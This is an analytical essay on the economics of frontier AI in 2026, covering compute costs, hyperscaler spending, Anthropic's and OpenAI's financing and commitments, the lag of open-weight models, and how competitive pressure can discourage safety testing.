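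In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent computing capacity. The deal covers all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes capacity at Colossus 2, though how much lower is unknown. Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Presumably Anthropic would rather do so than turn away customers who could quickly switch to OpenAI.

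The evidence for OpenAI is more scattered but supports the same conclusion. The company has disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so capacity roughly tripled each year. The $50 billion that Brockman expected for 2026 is about three times the reported $16 billion for 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more work per watt.

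The two companies' totals are not quite comparable because the companies treat sales through cloud services, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of the revenue and paid for none of the compute. Including the compute Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to its cloud customers might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter. This affects which company spends more, but probably doesn't change the growth rates much.

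OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep expanding their compute this quickly for many years unless the supply of chips grows faster. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two companies have been able to outgrow the market because they started small, with perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, which brings them to about 80 percent of the total within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

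Epoch also considers them the most likely cause of the 30 percent rise in chip rental prices. So competition adds to the cost of compute, because each developer wants more of it to keep up and together they bid up the price.

### What the cloud companies spend

Most of the money for chips and buildings initially comes from a few much larger companies, which analysts call hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet build data centers and rent out much of the capacity, while Meta builds mainly for itself. Their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, has grown about eightfold since 2020, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

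| Year | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion |
| 2021 | $131 billion |
| 2022 | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion |

Other published totals for 2026 are lower. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* takes its $725 billion from a Financial Times count of the four companies' plans after their first-quarter results, and gives $410 billion for 2025. Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $190 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, which leaves about $200 billion for Amazon. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives $495 billion, but it excludes Meta and dates from March, before the companies raised their plans.

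Vanguard doesn't date its series or name the companies in it. Its 2025 total is within 2 percent of the Financial Times figure, so it probably covers the same four companies. In that case, most of the $52 billion gap between the 2026 totals comes from later and higher expectations. Spending would have to speed up during the year to reach either total. Epoch AI measured $156 billion in the first quarter, a rate that would produce only $624 billion over the year, even though Epoch's list of hyperscalers usually includes a fifth company, Oracle.

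Epoch also expects more than $1 trillion in 2027. The analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's series then stay almost flat, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year through 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the developers' current growth. Epoch calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, capital expenditure would have to more than double each year for them to quadruple their compute annually, even allowing for better chips. Epoch doubts that spending can grow that fast unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

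These totals all include non-AI spending, such as ordinary cloud servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the money goes toward leases and power contracts for future capacity, and toward maintaining existing systems. Still, AI probably explains most of the increase. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI-related purchases account for most of a recent $68 billion addition to Microsoft's physical assets.

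Much AI spending has little to do with frontier models. About half of Google's computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch's best guess is that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

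Higher component prices also account for some of the increase. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to rising prices for memory chips and other components. Memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips by the spring of 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### The cost of a gigawatt

The industry measures large data centers by the electric power they can draw. One gigawatt would supply about 750,000 American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $900 million a year to operate.

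To combine the two figures, Epoch AI converts the building cost into an annual charge. It multiplies the price of each asset by a capital recovery factor, which is the share of the price that the owner must earn back each year to recover the full price plus a normal return before the asset wears out. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking equipment and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. With operating costs included, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. We can infer from these numbers that roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion goes to servers and networking, and $14 billion to nearly everything else.

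Electricity is a minor expense, costing about $0.6 billion a year, or 7 percent of the total, under Epoch's assumptions about prices and usage. Yet S&P Global describes power as the main constraint on new capacity. A company with $24 billion of equipment waiting for a grid connection loses far more from a year's delay than from paying double for electricity.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how long the chips remain useful. If they last only three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion, and if they last seven, it falls to about $7 billion. Their useful life depends partly on competitors. A three-year-old chip usually still works, but its owner may not be able to charge much for its use if others offer the same computing on newer chips for less.

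Published estimates range from $25 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt, mostly because they measure different things. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site, because cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity. S&P Global's range of $25 billion to $30 billion leaves out custom chips such as Google's and Amazon's. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, cost an estimated $35 billion.

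OpenAI forecasts internally that its capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, adding ten gigawatts to the 1.9 it had at the end of 2025 would cost $380 billion, nearly as much as all four cloud companies together spent on everything in 2025.

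## How developers raise the money and what they owe for it

Google and Meta can pay for most of their data centers out of profits, which come mainly from advertising. Both also borrow, but they can repay their lenders with advertising income even if their AI investments do poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so whatever they spend beyond their revenue has to come from investors, lenders and suppliers.

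### Selling shares

For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic sold shares only in private rounds. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of about $852 billion. In May, four investment firms led a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That valuation includes the new money, so the investors received about 6.7 percent of the company. It was about 20 times Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year), which had just passed $47 billion. Shareholders can't demand their money back, so that price only makes sense if they expect much more growth.

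Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and Anthropic (2026) put its own part of the proceeds at about $91.6 billion before fees. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, most of them suppliers of chips or computing, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. The listing was the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

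Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). If Anthropic had sold its shares to the public at that price, it would have raised about $31 billion more.

OpenAI is still private. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety and on cooperation with governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). By December 1, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, and OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Altman's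 explanation may well be sincere, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to wait, because it couldn't get the price it wanted from private investors.

### Loans backed by chips

Banks are wary of lending to a company that has never made a steady profit, so they often lend against the chips instead. A separate company, usually called a vehicle, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to the developer. It repays the loan with the developer's rent. If the developer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and lease them to someone else.

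One such vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of that, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a further $63 billion transaction for Anthropic's computing, again using Broadcom's technology (Bulusu, 2026, *Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic’s compute usage*).

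Chips are poor security for a loan. They lose value quickly, and they would lose the most if a large developer failed, because all its capacity would come onto the market at once. That probably explains why lenders wanted Broadcom's guarantee.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the rent in notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash, up to a limit of $42 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the terms among the contracts published with Anthropic's prospectus. The notes carry 9 percent interest a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9 percent, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Amazon held all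 of Anthropic's outstanding notes at the end of September, so Anthropic apparently hadn't yet used the arrangement.

### A circular deal, step by step

Suppliers often invest in the developers that buy from them. Critics call these deals circular, because some of the supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, index.vn reported. Anthropic uses its cash, including Amazon's investment, to rent Amazon's data centers and Trainium chips, and Amazon records the rent as revenue. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on those chips and earns revenue by selling some of the output through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. As Anthropic's revenue grows, investors value the company more highly, and Amazon records a higher value for its stake.

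Amazon's $5 billion would cover only about six months of the promised spending. Most of the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, so the deal doesn't create much artificial demand. The commitment, now at least $110 billion, is also a small part of Amazon's sales, about 1.5 percent of its revenue each year according to a calculation in Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026).

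Amazon's stake in Anthropic is a bigger worry because much of its value could disappear if investors changed their minds. Amazon valued the stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic had promised to spend. The two companies also disagree about its value. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion on the same day.

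A supplier can also pay its customer in shares. The network company Akamai gave Anthropic a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, covering about 5 percent of Akamai's stock. Two-fifths of the warrant takes effect with the first payment under an $11.6 billion contract. The rest takes effect in three steps as Anthropic commits $3 billion, $6 billion and $9 billion more (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *What the Next Billion Costs*). The fixed price was roughly the market price, so Anthropic gains only if Akamai's shares rise, as shares tend to do on news of a large customer.

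### Competitors as suppliers

Google competes with Anthropic through Gemini, but it also owns part of Anthropic and has sold the company at least $121.3 billion of future cloud computing. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts. Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in November. Google and Microsoft make money whichever developer wins, which may soften the rivalry a little, though they still want their own models to succeed.

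Anthropic's deal to rent computing from xAI's owner, SpaceX, has more than doubled since June. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and found that by October the price was about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, under two agreements. The filings also show that either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, one from January 2027 and the other from March 2027. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

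Musk could therefore take a great deal of computing away from a competitor next year, but it would be expensive for him. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent computing power in future years, and it is often hard to cancel. When Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2, it put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A second amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Smaller totals in earlier press reports are out of date. The payments are unevenly spread:

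| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion | about $30 billion |

The commitments average about $106 billion a year through the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. If revenue stayed at that rate, the commitments for the next 12 months would slightly exceed it, even without counting employees' pay.

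But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, worked out two paths for the next four quarters. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's pace of 47 percent a quarter, it will total $193.6 billion, which easily covers the commitments. If growth instead keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue will total $81.7 billion, leaving $11 billion after the commitments. Anthropic's other costs are running at roughly $23 billion a year, excluding the non-cash charge for its donation program, so it would be about $12 billion short. It could cover the shortfall with the money it has just raised, but not indefinitely, because the average annual commitment rises by about two-thirds after September 2027.

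Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of it depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own financing, or came with a right to terminate. Very little of that $213.8 billion falls in the first year.

Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer has to order capacity years before it knows how many customers it will have. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. How much safety this provides depends on how well Anthropic can predict its own growth, and a company whose revenue has just grown twelvefold has little experience to base a 10th percentile on.

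### The $80 billion loss

Rijo reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, meaning that the costs of running the business exceeded revenue by that amount. The company's net loss for the period was $80.7 billion, which press accounts sometimes mistake for money it spent.

Nearly all the difference comes from Amazon's convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, usually on terms set in advance. Suppose an investor lends a start-up $1 million and can exchange the loan for a tenth of the company. If the company becomes worth $100 million, the note is worth $10 million. A company that carries the note at its current value has to record the extra $9 million as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's rising valuation produced $94.3 billion of such charges in the first nine months of 2026, while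 its operating loss over the same period was about $1.3 billion.

Anthropic has an operating loss, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is too generous in calling it profitable based on a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. He is right that the $80 billion wasn't spent, but the notes still cost the other shareholders money because Amazon can exchange them for shares at far less than the current price.

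### Why the two companies' revenues differ

On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, a few weeks after a figure of about $70 billion had circulated. The difference came from accounting, not a loss of customers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the higher figure included OpenAI's sales through cloud companies, which investors had added to compare it with Anthropic because Anthropic counts such sales as revenue and OpenAI doesn't.

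Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes $20 to the developer and keeps $80 for computing and its own profit. A developer that reports gross revenue records $100 of sales and $80 of costs, while one that reports net revenue records $20 of sales. Both have $20 left, but the first looks five times as large and the second seems to have much better margins.

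Measured the same way, the two companies probably had about the same revenue in the autumn. The $70 billion that investors estimated for OpenAI is close to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. But the OpenAI estimate is for the end of September, while the Anthropic figure is an average over a quarter in which sales were rising quickly, so Anthropic's run rate for September would have been higher.

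### The fall in AI shares

Epoch AI expects the developers to run short of chips before money. The first serious test of that prediction came in autumn 2026.

Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8 percent on the day of the Financial Times report, and Oracle's fell 6 percent. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web. Reuters attributed that drop partly to worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

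Smaller companies had trouble raising money even before conditions were at their worst. Firmus, which operates AI data centers, withdrew a planned $5 billion listing in Australia, and CoreWeave's newest loan cost it a percentage point more than before, according to an October column in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Musk claimed on October 25 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He exaggerated, since the banks announced their $63 billion transaction for Anthropic's computing that same week. His company SpaceX also competes with many of the companies he was describing.

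Two weeks after the November 5 drop, Anthropic completed the largest listing in history. So Epoch's argument has held up for Anthropic, but it looks weaker for OpenAI, which had to lower its price, and weaker still for the suppliers. The suppliers' trouble could also affect the developers. Anthropic warned investors that some of its computing providers depend on borrowed money and might deliver late or not at all if they can't get it. Its contract with one of them, Lambda, includes a $34.9 billion part that ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on a data center.

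### The pressure to grow and release

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to make most of its payments whether or not it has customers for the computing, while its customers can mostly leave when they like. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year average about $194 million a day. If the company holds back a finished model for a month of extra testing, it still pays for that month's computing and loses whatever the model would have earned.

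Strict rules for customers also cost money. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is more than its operating loss for the period.

In the short run, however, Anthropic could delay a model for a few months without missing a payment. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which brought in about $118 billion more. That would cover about two and a half years of commitments with no revenue, if Anthropic had no other costs. For now, the stronger pressure against a delay comes from competitors, who would take its customers in the meantime. The contracts will matter more from late 2027, when the payments are larger and Anthropic may have spent much of its cash. OpenAI doesn't publish comparable accounts, so outsiders can't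 do the same calculation for it.

### Who could hold the company back

Anthropic's public shareholders will find it hard to force the company to put profit first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, so the status doesn't distinguish the two companies, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's status "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation." The status allows directors to give up profit for the mission but seldom compels them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors neglect the mission.

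The more important protection is control of the board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Suppliers such as Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no vote.

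Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not focused on AI safety. The founders would very likely win if they wanted to slow down and shareholders objected. If the trust wanted to slow down and the founders objected, it would probably need the support of employees, who also own shares.

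The OpenAI Foundation has a clearer power over safety. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. But the foundation is also a large shareholder, so the money it has for charity depends on OpenAI's success. Legal power is also of little use when the staff and the main supplier of computing oppose it, as the foundation's predecessor found when it tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023.

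Neither body can cancel a contract. If Anthropic's trust appointed directors who wanted to hold back a model, the company would still owe Amazon, Google and its other suppliers the same amounts on the same dates, and it might lose the part of Google's funding that depends on revenue. Anthropic could afford such a decision in 2027 with the cash it has now, but by 2029 it would also need about $117 billion a year to pay its suppliers.

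## Whether spending more keeps competitors away

Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for what they have ordered only if they keep charging much more for their models than it costs to run them, which is hard when a competitor sells a model nearly as good. Their investors presumably hope that the cost of frontier AI will keep most competitors away. That cost has kept out most newcomers, but it hasn't given any developer a secure lead.

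### Fixed costs and price wars

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into a very large fixed cost of training a general model, a much smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each use, and a low cost of running it for each customer.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and training, and each unit of work it sells costs $1 in computing. If it sells 10 billion units, its average cost is $2 per unit. A competitor that spends the same amount on research and training but sells only 2 billion units has an average cost of $6. Economists call this advantage economies of scale. Developers can also benefit from economies of scope. One model can check code, plan a holiday and answer medical questions, so a developer that has paid to train it can enter a new line of business cheaply.

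The cost of staying at the frontier limits how many developers the market can support. If customers pay the industry $50 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year, there is room for five developers. If that cost doubles and the $50 billion stays the same, there is room for only two. Korinek and Vipra thought that rising training costs were pushing the market toward monopoly and growing demand was pushing it the other way, but they couldn't say which would rise faster.

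The few firms that remain may still struggle to make a profit. Once a developer has spent the $10 billion on a model, any price above $1 is better than losing the customer. If two developers have equally good models, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to $1, and neither recovers its research costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in November 2024. On a popular leaderboard where users judged pairs of answers, the top model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating the second and a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months.

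### What has held since 2024

Korinek and Vipra expected compute to remain a bottleneck, and the rise in chip rental prices in 2026 supports that view. They were also right that a large early lead might not last. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft together received 69 percent of spending on generative AI. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's revenue was probably about the same as OpenAI's.

Their account of prices fits less well. Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40 percent in 2025 is well above what Bertrand competition would allow, so customers evidently don't regard the models as interchangeable. Serving the models isn't especially cheap either. It accounted for more than a quarter of Anthropic's expenses that year.

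They also noted that simple extrapolation implied trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million to train in 2023. At the growth rate they cited, about threefold a year, its counterpart in September 2026 would have cost nearly $3 billion. The higher estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training run is only $1.7 billion. Developers seem to have spent much of their extra money on experiments and serving customers instead.

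Korinek and Vipra worried that large technology companies would use their control of computing power to put independent developers at a disadvantage. Google and SpaceX have so far preferred to sell Anthropic as much computing power as they can, but SpaceX can cancel its agreement with 90 days' notice, so the concern remains.

### How a lead grows or shrinks

A lead can grow because a better model brings in more revenue, which buys compute for more experiments and a better next model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than of ability, because revenue pays for further investment. It adds that closed developers may be able to train directly on feedback from their users.

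Korinek and Vipra describe a stronger version, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. The developer with the best internal model uses that model for programming and research, so it finishes its next model sooner. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, its lead grows until no competitor can catch up. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

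Followers have advantages too. They know that what they are building is possible, and because they build it later, they have cheaper computing and better methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first, o1. Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, and a follower can train its model on the output of a leader's model (distillation).

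Epoch AI questions whether hiring away researchers and copying published methods help followers more than leaders, since leaders can do both too. A method that makes everyone twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. A follower that learns a new method on the day of a release still needs perhaps three months for its own training run. Epoch thinks distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. It admits that the evidence is thin.

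### Measuring the lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

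The result depends a good deal on the date used. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Because Moonshot released nothing better over the next 29 days, the gap grew to 93 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's own service on October 23, when the gap was 52 days.

The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Part of the difference from Raschka's figure comes from timing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates Barry's finding to October 16, before Kimi's weights were available, so the two measurements concern different models.

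The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. A general index averages many abilities, so a follower can score close to the leader while being well behind on one of them. Developers can also train for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A short gap on a well-known index may therefore be partly due to training for the test.

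Is the gap closing? Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide recent AI into three eras and conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new one. It took them 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and about five to six months to match the closed models that began the current era of AI agents. But three eras are very few data points, and the leaders had moved on by the time the followers arrived. Raschka's gaps at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does find some narrowing in cybersecurity, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

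None of these measures can include models that developers have kept to themselves. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described an open-weight model with similar abilities about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, but Anthropic must have had Mythos for some time before announcing it. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that its training ended in mid-February, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's score 175 days after that release, so Anthropic's real lead over Ergo could be as long as nine and a half months. The lead is probably shorter, because Amazon must also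 have finished Ergo some time before releasing it.

Even a nine-month lag is short given how much the leaders spend. With compute growing about fourfold a year, a follower with a tenth of a leader's compute would be about 20 months behind if only compute mattered. Followers evidently close most of that gap with better methods, many of them copied.

### Late entrants and big spenders

xAI is the best evidence that money can buy a place at the frontier. Its Grok-2 ranked third among developers' best models in November 2024, and Korinek and Vipra noted that xAI had needed only 17 months to get there. They concluded that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

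Money was less useful for getting ahead. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The costs assume the same chips, utilization and price as the $694 million hypothetical run described earlier, so they show the relative size of the training runs better than what each company paid.

| Model | Release | Operations | Cost at equal prices | Score |
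|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | $694 million | 147 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | $92 million | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | $6 million | 146 |

The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the margins of error on all three scores overlap. But if the estimates are roughly right, xAI used more than 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek to get a similar model less than five months sooner. Its decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic also suggests that it had trouble finding enough profitable uses for the chips itself.

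Meta's results have been uneven. It was late to language models and gave its Llama models away, which it could afford because it earns its money from advertising. Llama 3.1 came close to the best closed models in 2024, but Llama 4 Maverick disappointed the following year. In April 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 156 a month earlier, and GPT-5.5, released two weeks after Muse Spark, scored 158. Meta planned up to $145 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, much of it for other purposes, and still didn't take the lead. But its wealth let it try again after a failure that might well have finished a start-up.

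DeepSeek got close to OpenAI with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model that alarmed investors in January 2025, with about 4×10^24 operations, a tenth of its rough guess for OpenAI's o1. Epoch warns that many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated. The comparison covers the training runs but leaves out most of the experiments behind them, and DeepSeek was using an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. Epoch also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four months.

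Some start-ups with wealthy backers stopped trying to compete at the frontier. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid the company $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in all three deals. These start-ups had enough money to begin but no large business to pay for the next, more expensive model. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, while the market for open ones is crowded. High costs seem to protect the leaders from newcomers trying to overtake them, but not from developers that follow a few months behind.

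### What a short lead is worth

Followers limit what a leader can charge for work that older models can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Willison found that it scored 55 on one index, against 58 for Opus. But the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, as Interconnects points out, and many customers pay extra for those models. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they chose.

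Short leads make commercial competition more intense, because even three months in front can be worth a great deal. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and some of that would have gone elsewhere if its models had been a generation behind. To keep customers who would switch, a developer has to renew its lead constantly. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era.

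Falling behind once is also less serious for a well-funded developer. In October 2026 Epoch AI found Google's Gemini closer to the frontier than at any time since February, so Google had fallen behind and largely recovered within the year. If a well-funded developer held back a model for two months of safety testing, it would lose sales but could very likely catch up again. Being first with a particular model therefore matters less to such a company than the pace of releases suggests.

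That reassurance depends on the feedback loop staying weak. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a three-month lead at the right moment could become permanent, and a developer who expects this has reason to treat every month as possibly decisive. The gaps between developers' public models since 2024 show no sign of a leader pulling away, but such a lead would appear first in models that developers use internally, which outsiders can't measure.

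## Why a race can lead developers to take more risk

When developers are only a few months apart, the leader can fall behind by spending two months on a safety test. Whether it skips the test depends on how much it would lose by coming second and on whether its rivals would wait too. Researchers have studied this trade-off with formal models since at least 2013. These models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they can't predict what a particular company will do.

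### A race decided by one choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

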